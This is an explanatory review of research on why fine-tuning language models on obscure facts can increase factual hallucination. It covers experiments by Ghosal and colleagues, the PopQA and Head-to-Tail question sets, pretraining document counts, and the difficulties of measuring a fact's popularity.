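# Fact popularity and the hallucination caused by fine-tuning

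## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers usually train it in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous number of books, articles and web pages, and picks up most of its factual knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with correct answers. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that correct answers about some people make much better examples than correct answers about others.

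Ghosal and colleagues collected questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and split them in half by the subject's popularity, measured in monthly Wikipedia page views. The more popular half included the occupation of Vanessa Angel (157,667 views) and the less popular half included that of Edwin Wallock (68 views). The correct answer for both is "actor". They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the more popular half (FT-Top) and another on the less popular half (FT-Bottom), then asked both copies other questions, none of which had any of those three answers. The FT-Bottom copy scored about seven percentage points lower.

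Every training example was true, and the two halves had the same mix of questions and answers. "Harm" here means that one way of fine-tuning gives worse results than the other. Both fine-tuned copies did far better than the base model (the model after pretraining alone) did when prompted directly. This is unsurprising, since a base model may respond to a question with more questions, and almost any fine-tuning on question-answer pairs will stop this.

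### How researchers ask and mark the questions

The studies treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Text can express the same triple in many forms. In pretraining, the model might see this one as "The capital of the USA is Washington D.C.", and in fine-tuning as a question followed by the answer. This fine-tuning is meant to teach the model to answer questions with facts it learned in pretraining.

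Most of the questions come from Wikidata, the free database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built the widely used PopQA set by drawing triples for 16 relations and putting each subject into a question template they wrote for the relation. The test is closed-book question answering, in which the model gets no documents and has to answer from its weights. Researchers also use different questions for fine-tuning and testing. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, also removed training questions that shared a subject or an answer with the test set.

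Answers are usually marked by "exact match", a name that covers more than one procedure. Ghosal and colleagues let the model produce up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), put the output in lower case, and accept it if any listed answer occurs anywhere inside it. This rule would accept "contractor" when the listed answer is "actor". A stricter rule can reject correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 base-model answers that had failed exact match, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were more general or more specific than the listed one. Such errors should mostly cancel when two copies of a model are marked by the same rule, unless one of the training sets also changes how the model phrases its answers.

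A bigger worry is that a model can guess correctly without having stored the fact. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models could often guess a person's nationality from the name alone, and that a model asked for the colour of something tends to answer "red". A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of a stored fact for some relations than for others.

### What counts as a hallucination

Gekhman and colleagues adopt an existing distinction between two kinds of hallucination. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts a text the user supplied, as when a summary misreports a document, while a factuality hallucination contradicts facts about the world. The research on fact popularity concerns only factuality hallucinations in which the model could give the right answer before fine-tuning but gives a wrong one afterwards.

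Few experiments observe that change directly. Gekhman and colleagues infer it from test accuracy. They reason that two fine-tuned copies of a model will both fail the test questions that the base model couldn't answer, because nothing in the fine-tuning set helps with them. If one copy scores lower overall, the difference must come from questions that the base model could answer. Their data support the first step well, since no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the "unknown" test questions right. The argument also requires that the model actually answered the questions it got wrong, since a model that replies "I don't know" loses the mark without making anything up. In the ordinary fine-tuning run for which Gekhman and colleagues report how often the model answered, it answered every question.

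Other designs come closer to the definition. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes an experiment that tracks accuracy only on facts the base model answers reliably. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, keep only the facts that a model got right beforehand and count how many it gets wrong afterwards. Across all of this work, a fine-tuning-induced hallucination can be defined as a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model could otherwise have answered correctly.

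This definition does not distinguish between causes of a wrong answer. The fact may still be in the weights while the model outputs something else, or training may have erased it. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately count both cases together. The difference matters for explaining the error and for fixing it, because a suppressed fact is presumably easier to recover than an erased one.

The definition also leaves out much of what people usually mean by hallucination. Suppose a user asks for an essay with references and the model invents a journal article. The definition doesn't cover this, because there was no true fact about the article for the model to lose. Long answers also fit the definition badly. They tend to mix true and false claims, sometimes with a single error in a hundred lines, so researchers have to grade each claim separately. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues,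 2026) splits each response into small claims, checks each one against retrieved evidence, and reports the share that the evidence supports. A model can raise that share by saying less, and one of the paper's scores counts a refusal as fully supported. A one-word answer about an actor avoids these problems, which is a large part of why the short format is attractive, but also why its results may not carry over to essays and biographies.

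### Four variables that are easy to confuse

"Obscure", "rare", "unfamiliar" and "new" often stand in for one another in this literature. They refer to different things.

| Variable | What it describes | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining frequency | How often a fact, or an entity in it, occurs in the pretraining text | Counts over the text, where it is public |
| Popularity | How well known an entity is | Wikipedia page views, links to its page, or the number of recorded facts that mention it |
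| Knowledge | Whether the base model can produce the answer | Repeated prompting before fine-tuning |
| Novelty | Whether the fact was absent from the pretraining text | Seldom measurable outside simulations |

Researchers use popularity mainly because frequency is hard to measure. Mallen and colleagues point out that counting entities means linking names to the right people and places across billions of tokens, and that the makers of several models, including GPT-3, never released the training text. Page views are easy to get, but they are counted for a person or place, not for each fact, and a fact about a famous person can still be rare. Many pages will mention that an actress acts, but perhaps only a handful will mention where she went to school.

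Popularity is also an imprecise guide to what a model knows. On PopQA, Mallen and colleagues found that the correlation between the subject's (log) popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.1 for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, a small model, and roughly 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model they tried. Splitting a question set by popularity will therefore leave some facts the model knows in the less popular half and some it doesn't know in the more popular half. In one test, on history questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU, Ghosal and colleagues had no page views, so they sorted the questions by the base model's loss, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. They still call the two halves FT-Top and FT-Bottom, which can obscure the fact that this split is closer to one by knowledge than by popularity.

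A fact may occur twice in the pretraining text, yet the model may never produce it when prompted, so it counts as unknown although it is not new. A model may also guess correctly about someone it never read about, which makes a new fact count as known. Gekhman and colleagues sort facts by prompting and then call the unknown ones new knowledge. That shorthand is reasonable for their purposes but misleading when the question is whether rarity by itself does harm.

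### Whose popularity

Researchers who have chosen a measure of popularity must also specify what they apply it to. They can measure the popularity of the subject of the fact used in fine-tuning, the answer to that fact, or the fact they test afterwards, which has its own subject and answer.

In the experiment with the two actors, Ghosal and colleagues varied the subject of the fine-tuned fact but kept its answer the same. They did this because famous subjects in an ordinary question set might tend to have different answers from obscure ones, and a model could be picking up the answers. They then report accuracy on test sets that include progressively less popular subjects, so their results separate the popularity of the tested fact from that of the fine-tuned fact.

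Zhang and colleagues measure popularity by the answer in the triple instead of the subject. They call a fact popular if many other facts in their database have the same answer. By that measure (Edwin Wallock, occupation, actor) would be popular, since many people are actors, whereas Ghosal and colleagues use it as an example of an obscure fact. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the popularity of the fact they change from that of the facts they check afterwards, and they teach the model false replacements, for instance that the capital of France is Lyon. They conclude that popular facts are more easily damaged. This sounds like the reverse of the finding about the two actors, but neither result refutes the other on its face, because the two groups measure the popularity of different entities after different kinds of training.

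### Schulman's conjecture and the claim that goes beyond it

The idea that true answers can teach a model to make things up is older than any of these experiments. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, put it in terms of imitation. Suppose a human demonstrator writes *x* while relying on some piece of information *h* that the model lacks. A model trained to reproduce what the demonstrator writes has to match

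P(*x*) = Σₕ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*),

and sampling from that distribution is equivalent to picking a value of *h* from the model's own prior and then writing as though it were established. The model guesses, and it takes over the demonstrator's confidence along with the wording.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2023 talk, which the technology site The Decoder reported. He pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the fine-tuning set includes a question about the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output what it has stored. But if another question is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and "Solo" is not in the graph, the model learns to answer even when it has not stored the fact. The people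 who write the examples cannot tell which of these behaviors they are teaching, because they do not know which facts the model has stored. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model trains on the output of a larger one.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added a necessary step to the argument. Training a model on an answer it does not know may only make it memorise that question-answer pair, which is harmless. Training does damage if the model generalises from such examples, because it then learns to produce something plausible.

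Readers of Goldberg's post immediately objected. One pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote and in which supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination relative to the base model. That result and the conjecture can both be true, because the conjecture is about which examples to fine-tune on. In the experiment with the two actors, both fine-tuned copies beat the base model, but one was clearly worse than the other. Another reader thought the argument held only if fine-tuning left the graph unchanged, because a model whose weights are all updated would just learn "Solo". Goldberg's extra step partly answers this objection, since a model can learn "Solo" and the bad habit together.

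Schulman's conjecture is that fine-tuning on facts a model did not learn in pretraining teaches it to hallucinate. Ghosal and colleagues further claim that fine-tuning on obscure facts does harm even when those facts were in the pretraining text. On their account, a model stores facts more or less strongly, and when a fact is weakly stored, the model gains little from using the subject of the question. It can do nearly as well by giving a stock answer for that type of question, such as "actor" for an occupation, and this shortcut then spreads to subjects whose facts it has stored well. Their account suggests that the harm grows gradually as facts are stored more weakly, rather than starting at a cutoff between known and unknown facts.

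Telling the two apart requires fine-tuning on facts that were certainly in the pretraining text but occurred there with different frequencies. Ghosal and colleagues did this in a simulation, where they controlled the text, and fine-tuning on obscure facts still gave worse results. With a real model, they could only estimate frequency from page views. People outside the developer can't easily tell whether such a model's pretraining text mentioned Edwin Wallock's occupation once, several times or never. Gekhman and colleagues attribute the real-model result to the model being less familiar with unpopular facts, and they take this as support for their own finding about unknown facts.

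## Corpus counts and question sets sorted by popularity

The claim that obscure facts make worse training examples assumes that a model stores a fact less firmly when its pretraining text rarely states it. If that text is public, researchers can test this assumption by counting how often each fact appears. Otherwise, they group questions by the popularity of the facts they ask about and compare the model's accuracy across the groups.

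### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many documents in a model's pretraining text are relevant to a given question. They took two existing question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and picked out one entity from each question and one from its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" these are Dante and Florence. They counted a document as relevant if it mentions both entities. To find these mentions, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over five collections of text, including the Pile (825 gigabytes) and the English part of ROOTS (490 gigabytes). This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

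A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues drew 300 TriviaQA questions and read one relevant document for each. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained some useful information, and 40% were no help. So a question with 300 relevant documents may have only about 100 that state the fact.

They prompted several families of models with four worked examples before each question. The largest model was BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and which the BigScience collaboration trained on ROOTS. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents to over 55% for those with about 10,000. Accuracy rose similarly for GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, and for both families on Natural Questions.

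Counting the documents that mention one entity predicts accuracy less well than counting those that mention both. The number of documents that mention Dante correlates with accuracy on questions about him, as does the number that mention Florence. But both correlations disappear among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. Training on many documents about a person does not seem to help a model with a fact that those documents rarely mention.

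Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring the accuracy of the people who had annotated Natural Questions. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The annotators had the Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores only show that the rare answers are easy to read off a page. GPT-Neo models showed the same reversed trend when the prompt included the right paragraph. These results rule out the idea that the rare questions are badly worded, but rare facts could still be harder to memorise for some other reason, such as unusual names.

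To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They then drew 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did about equally badly on questions that originally had few, because the first model rarely answered those correctly even with the documents in its training data.

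This is stronger evidence than the curve, since both models answered the same questions. But the experiment only compares a fact's original document count with zero, never ten documents with a thousand, so the evidence for the curve's shape is still only correlational. The deletions were also crude. They removed about 30% of C4, including whatever else those documents said about the same people and places, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that this made the second model slightly worse overall, so they compare the models only on questions whose documents they had removed. But a generally weaker model would presumably be a little weaker on those too.

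### Tracking every mention through pretraining

An entity linker is likely to miss a page that refers to Dante only as "the poet". To catch such mentions, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, combined an entity linker with Wikipedia's own links and a program that works out what pronouns and phrases like "the team" refer to. They labelled some 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities across English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens. They split this text into 10.5 million chunks and trained 12 models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on it. Because they recorded which chunks each model saw at which step, they could count how often a fact's subject and answer had appeared together by any point in training.

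The labelling is worthwhile because string searches for names give poor counts. "Buffalo", for example, may be a city, a football team or an animal. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for all of an entity's known aliases and ignored capitalization, the share of retrieved chunks that were about the entity fell as low as 27%. With their own index, the share stayed above 97%.

They tested the models on the PopQA questions. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks, but size made little difference below that. They also compared five predictors of the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy: the number of chunks mentioning both the subject and the answer, the number mentioning the subject, the number mentioning the answer, the subject's Wikipedia page views, and the answer's Wikipedia page views. The number of chunks mentioning both tracked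 accuracy best, and the same was true for models trained on text from outside Wikipedia.

Even this careful count leaves much unexplained. The model learned some facts that had appeared together only 1 to 10 times between two checkpoints, and forgot some that had appeared over 1,000 times. Wording may be part of the reason. Among frequent facts, the ones the model got right had more often appeared with both entities named explicitly, such as "Donald Trump" rather than "the 47th president". This is only a correlation, because Gottesman and colleagues did not rewrite any mentions to see whether accuracy changed.

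Another of their experiments suggests that frequency affects both whether a model has a fact and how firmly it holds it. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and asked the model to complete "The capital of France is". The model adopted the false answer most readily when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in pretraining. The test doesn't change the model's weights, so it measures how easily a prompt can override a fact, not how easily training can damage it.

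### Three question sets

When developers keep the pretraining text private, researchers can still ask a model about entities of differing popularity. Ordinary question sets don't suit this well because their subjects are mostly famous, as Mallen and colleagues found in Natural Questions.

PopQA has about 14,000 questions, each labelled with its subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% correctly overall, and GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, they scored 19% and 16%. The effect of popularity varies a lot with the relation. Accuracy rises steadily with popularity for questions about who directed a film, but shows no trend for questions about which country something is in, probably because models can often guess the country from the name.

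Sciavolino and colleagues introduced EntityQuestions, which is older than PopQA, in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). They also built it from Wikidata facts, but measured an entity's frequency by the number of Wikipedia links. The set doesn't record which Wikidata entity each question is about, so Mallen and colleagues had to match names themselves and could use only the 82% of questions whose subject had a unique match. On those questions, as on PopQA, they found that larger models improved mostly on popular subjects.

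Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge. They sorted entities from most to least popular and divided them into a "head", "torso" and "tail", each with a third of the total popularity. For films, where popularity meant votes on the database IMDb, the head had 767 titles, the torso 4,113, and the tail about 7.5 million. They drew equal numbers of questions from each part, so an average over the whole set gives head entities far more weight than a random draw from the database would.

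Unlike Mallen and colleagues, they told the models to reply "unsure" when not confident, so their results separate wrong answers from missing ones. ChatGPT marked the answers, and its marks matched human judgement on 98% of a sample of 840.

| Model | Band | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
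| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Both models got fewer questions right as the subject became more obscure, but only Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave more wrong answers. GPT-4 gave fewer because it declined to answer far more often. Of the questions it attempted, GPT-4 got 37% wrong in the head (the most popular subjects) and 46% wrong in the tail (the least popular). Popularity therefore predicts what a model can recall better than how often it will hallucinate, because hallucination also depends on whether the model declines when it can't recall the answer.

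Obscurity also explains only part of the difficulty. GPT-4 scored only 46% even on the most popular tenth of the head questions. On books, it scored slightly higher on torso questions (24.3%) than on head questions (22.8%).

### Whether larger models close the gap

Kandpal and colleagues concluded that larger models are much better at rare facts, while Mallen and colleagues found almost no improvement. I don't think

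 the two findings conflict as much as this suggests. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size. On such a line, each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points, so a threefold increase adds only about half as many. Mallen and colleagues saw accuracy on the least popular PopQA questions go from 15% to 16% between models of 6 and 20 billion parameters, which is roughly a threefold increase. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained span only a sixfold range. Slow growth can easily look like none over so short a distance.

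The studies also differ in what counts as rare. Mallen and colleagues suspect that earlier work found large gains from model size because its question sets were full of popular entities. A Natural Questions item with 50 relevant documents may well be less obscure than a typical question about PopQA's least popular entities.

Either way, the gains were slow. Kandpal and colleagues extended their line to estimate how large BLOOM would have to be to match people, or a strong supervised system, on rare facts. They give more than 10¹⁸ parameters in their detailed analysis but one quadrillion (10¹⁵) in their introduction. Both estimates lie far beyond the largest model on the line and apply to bigger versions of BLOOM, so they are a poor guide to later models, whose developers changed much more than the size.

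### Where each measure of popularity misleads

One study defined "rare" as fewer than 100 shared chunks, while another study's definition covered more than 99.9% of all films. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that long-tail knowledge has no single agreed definition. The measures behind these definitions also have different flaws.

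Page views measure how often people read about an entity, which can differ from how often it appears in a model's pretraining text. A little-known politician who suddenly makes the news may get many views after developers have collected that text. Page views also measure the popularity of an entity rather than of a particular fact about it. This probably matters most for rare facts, where Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents about the subject no longer predicted accuracy.

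Counts of links between Wikipedia pages are more closely tied to the text. But Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention of an entity on a page, so a page that mentions someone once counts the same as one that discusses them at length. Link counts also don't show which facts those pages contain.

The number of Wikidata statements about an entity depends on how thoroughly people have catalogued it. Sun and colleagues had to use both this kind of measure and measures of traffic, because not every database records views or votes. The torso often held around 15% of entities when they measured popularity by the number of recorded facts or authored works, but 0.05% of films when they used IMDb votes. An entity could therefore change bands when the measure changes, even if people write about it just as often.

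*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines seven statistics, including page views, links, Wikidata statements and the length of the Wikipedia page. It uses machine learning to give more weight to the statistics that best indicate whether a model will answer accurately. This suits its purpose of adjusting scores for question difficulty, but using the combined measure as evidence that popularity causes accuracy would be circular, because accuracy helped to set the weights.

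Ghosal and colleagues used a model's loss on a question for one test. That loss also depends on the model, so two models that learned from the same text can have different losses on the same question. Loss can also be low because the question has familiar wording or an answer that is easy to guess.

Counts of documents or chunks that mention both the subject and the answer have the best support, from Kandpal and colleagues and from Gottesman and colleagues. They take a lot of computation, and many of the counted documents don't state the fact. They also require the pretraining text, although another corpus may be good enough for ranking facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared the counts for TriviaQA questions across their five collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If a private collection resembles the public ones, a fact that is rare in C4 is probably rare in the private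 collection too, but the number of occurrences could be very different.

These faults can bias a fine-tuning experiment in different directions. Random errors in a measure put some frequent facts in the obscure half and some rare ones in the popular half, which should make any effect of frequency look smaller than it is. A measure that also reflects something else, such as how easily a model can guess the answer from a name, could make the effect look larger.

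### Popularity in newer models

Most of the results so far come from models that are several years old. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested three newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They prompted each model to list all the facts it could about an entity as triples, then compared the output with facts from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of the model's triples that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model produced. They sampled 200 entities from each of three bands, defined by the number of Wikidata statements about the entity: fewer than 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or more.

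GPT-5.4's recall was 34% in the lower two bands and 47% in the top band, while its precision fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 35% to 47% and its precision from 37% to 48%. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed near 9% in every band, and its precision barely changed.

These results don't establish that popularity no longer matters for some models. The models were told in the prompt that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10, which encouraged longer answers about famous entities. The web also has much more about a famous entity than 20 pages can hold, and a true statement missing from those pages would lower GPT-5.4's measured precision. Llama 4 Scout judged all three models, including itself. Finally, Giordano and Razniewski excluded entities with short Wikipedia articles or fewer than 10 Wikidata statements, so even their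 lowest popularity band leaves out the most obscure entities.

Models also make a particular kind of error about famous subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together. To find such errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, Cheang and colleagues called the error "associated", meaning that it came from something the model had learned about the subject. They called other errors "unassociated".

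For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Cheang and colleagues sorted the results into three bands by the subject's page views. In the lowest band, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the highest, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. The total error rate therefore fell from 95% to 48%, as earlier work linking popularity to hallucination would predict, although Cheang and colleagues say their results contradict that work. The new finding is that associated errors rose from about 1% of all mistakes on the least popular subjects to 29% on the most popular. The exact shares depend on the choice of cutoff.

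Two of GPT-4's mistakes on Head-to-Tail look like examples of the two types, although nobody ran this test on them. When asked for the profession of Tj Singh, who worked on visual effects, GPT-4 answered "actor", a stock answer for someone in the film business. When asked who wrote the 1996 book *Choke*, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods.

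### Missing facts and facts that are hard to recall

A model that gives a wrong answer about an obscure subject may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The group includes Gekhman and Yona, who had earlier studied fine-tuning on unknown facts.

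To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the roughly 100 words of Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as "encoded" if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two asking for the answer and two asking for the subject given the answer. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

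They then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model reason before answering helped more with the obscure facts, and cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

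This conclusion depends partly on how one compares the numbers. The gap in encoding is only five points, but no gap can be large when both figures are close to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded 5.5% of the obscure facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an elevenfold difference. Failures of recall were only about 2.4 times as common for obscure facts. Rarity still makes a fact much more likely to be missing, even though missing facts now account for few of the errors.

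The two tests are also unequal by design, since a fact counts as encoded after one success with a lot of help but counts as known only after four successes with no help. The results may not hold for much less popular facts, since Calderon and colleagues point out that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent ones. Smaller models also failed to encode many more facts. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the model with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.

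It is less clear why rare facts should be hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall suffers when a question differs from the form in which the fact appeared in training. The results for reverse questions fit this idea, because nearly all the models did worse on them. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But the exact wording of a question does not seem to matter. The researchers compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests.

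This is another reason not to assume, when fine-tuning a model, that facts it can't produce when prompted are new to it. However, the commercial models that Calderon and colleagues tested had already been fine-tuned, so the study can't show how much of the difficulty with rare facts was there after pretraining and how much later training added.

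## Fine-tuning experiments on popular and obscure facts

Language models are less likely to have stored obscure facts than popular ones, and they are worse at recalling the obscure facts they have stored. The claim that training on obscure facts also makes a model worse at answering questions about other things needs separate evidence. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments that Ghosal and colleagues ran on two models and presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

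### One answer for each kind of question

The experiment with the two actors, Vanessa Angel and Edwin Wallock, used a set called PopQA-Controlled. Its three training answers (USA, soccer and actor) are the most common ones in PopQA for questions about countries, sports and occupations. None of the test questions had these answers. FT-Top included questions such as "In what country is Chrysler?" (55,586 page views), while FT-Bottom included questions such as "In what country is Robinson?" (142 page views).

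| Model | Correct answers on the test set |
|---|---|
| Base model, prompted directly | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuned on FT-Bottom | 37.4% |
| Fine-tuned on FT-Top | 44.5% |

Fine-tuning on obscure facts raised accuracy by 17.3 points, about 70% of the 24.4-point gain from fine-tuning on popular ones. The "harm" from obscure facts is the 7.1-point difference between these gains. The base model is also a low baseline, because Ghosal and colleagues prompted it without any worked examples. These totals don't show how many questions the base model got right and the FT-Bottom copy then got wrong, which is the number needed to measure fine-tuning-induced hallucination under the strict definition.

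The answers and the mix of questions can't explain the gap, because they are the same in both halves. A model that had only learned to answer "actor" to every question about an occupation would score zero on the test questions.

Fixing the answers also lets a model get every training example in either half of PopQA-Controlled right without using the subject's name, since the kind of question determines the answer. In ordinary question sets, each kind of question has many possible answers, so a model that ignores the name gets more answers wrong. Ghosal and colleagues report a gap of 6 points on PopQA as a whole, only slightly smaller than the gap on PopQA-Controlled, so the fixed answers seem to exaggerate the effect of obscure facts only a little.

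The two halves probably also differ in how ambiguous their names are. Obscure subjects probably share their names with something better known more often than famous subjects do, and holding the answers fixed doesn't remove that difference. Many places are called Robinson, for example, and a model may associate the name with a person before any place. Training the model to answer "USA" may then teach it to disregard what it associates with a name, which could do harm even if the fact about this particular Robinson were well stored. Chrysler doesn't have this problem. Ghosal and colleagues could have checked whether ambiguity matters by leaving out ambiguous names.

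The experiment also varies the popularity of the subject but not of the answer. PopQA records Wikipedia page views for both, and *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks questions by the average of the two. Using that average here wouldn't change the order of questions of one kind, because they all have the same answer. However, USA, soccer and actor are all very common answers, so the result applies to obscure subjects with common answers and could be different for obscure subjects with obscure answers.

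### Which test questions suffer

Ghosal and colleagues ranked the test questions by the popularity of their subjects and plotted each copy's accuracy on the most popular 10%, the most popular 20%, and so on up to the full set. The FT-Top and FT-Bottom copies did about equally well on the most popular 20%. As the set expanded to include more obscure questions, the FT-Top copy became more accurate than the FT-Bottom copy.

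Because each point on such a plot averages over all the more popular questions as well, the plot understates how large the gap becomes. Let *G*(*x*) be the gap on the most popular fraction *x* of the questions, and *g*(*x*) the gap on questions at exactly that popularity. Then

*G*(*x*) = (1/*x*) ∫₀ˣ *g*(*u*) d*u*, so *g*(*x*) = *G*(*x*) + *x* *G*′(*x*).

Wherever *G* is rising, the gap on the newly added questions is larger than the plotted gap. For example, if the gap is roughly zero over the first fifth of the questions and 7.1 points overall, it must average about 9 points over the rest.

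The pattern among the most obscure questions is less clear. Ghosal and colleagues write that the gap widens, "dropping sharply around the 70th popularity percentile", which could describe a drop in accuracy or in the gap itself. A shrinking gap would make sense, since neither copy can answer a question about a fact the model never stored, however it was fine-tuned. On the full PopQA and EntityQuestions sets, they found that the choice of training data mattered most between the 30th and 60th percentiles. This also suggests that the facts most at risk are those the model has stored only weakly.

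Ghosal and colleagues found that FT-Top had the advantage over FT-Bottom on obscure test questions. This can't be explained just by a model doing best on questions that resemble its training examples, because FT-Bottom would then do better on obscure questions and FT-Top would help most on popular ones. They conclude that popular facts make better training examples, even for a developer who wants good answers about obscure subjects.

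I would accept the first half of that argument more readily than the second.

The results rule out matching by popularity, but models seem to benefit when the fine-tuning and test facts are matched by how reliably the base model can complete them. In *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) put each fact into 21 sentence templates, sampled ten completions of each from a base model, and sorted the facts into five levels by the share of correct completions. They then fine-tuned four models on 60 examples from a single level and tested them on all five.

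Models tended to do best on test facts from the level they had trained on. Llama 3 8B, for example, was tested on facts it had completed correctly at least once but no more than a quarter of the time. It answered 33.8% of these correctly after training on facts from the same level, and 16.4% after training on the facts it knew best. The other three models showed a similar twofold difference. All the training questions were about locations, but Llama 2 7B showed the same difference on questions about unrelated topics (21.1% against 10.7%). This suggests that the weakly known training facts did more than teach the models which places make likely answers.

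These results are compatible with those of Ghosal and colleagues, because popularity is only a rough guide to how well a model has learned a fact. The less popular half of a dataset will contain facts from all five levels, including some that the model never gets right, and Ye and colleagues found that training on those did the most damage to well-known facts. The two studies lead to different advice, however. Training on famous facts looks like a good way to improve answers about obscure subjects in general, but it may be a poor way to get a model to produce the particular facts it has learned only weakly.

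### Ordinary question sets

Ghosal and colleagues next used PopQA, the history questions from MMLU, and part of EntityQuestions, without restricting the answers. They fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model, each with 7 billion parameters. For PopQA and EntityQuestions, they compared four training sets: FT-Top, FT-Bottom, a random half of the questions, and all of the questions (FT-Whole).

Ghosal and colleagues chose the training settings, including the learning rate and when to stop, separately for each training set. A single choice of settings might have suited popular facts better than obscure ones. They also tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. LoRA did better on the validation questions every time, so all the results are for models fine-tuned with LoRA. They don't specify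 how popular the validation questions were. If these questions came from the same half as the training questions, the settings chosen for FT-Bottom may have been best for obscure questions rather than for the test set.

FT-Bottom did worst on both PopQA and EntityQuestions, with both models. Much as before, the gap was small on the most popular 10% of test questions, widened as less popular questions were added, and remained when the test included the least popular ones.

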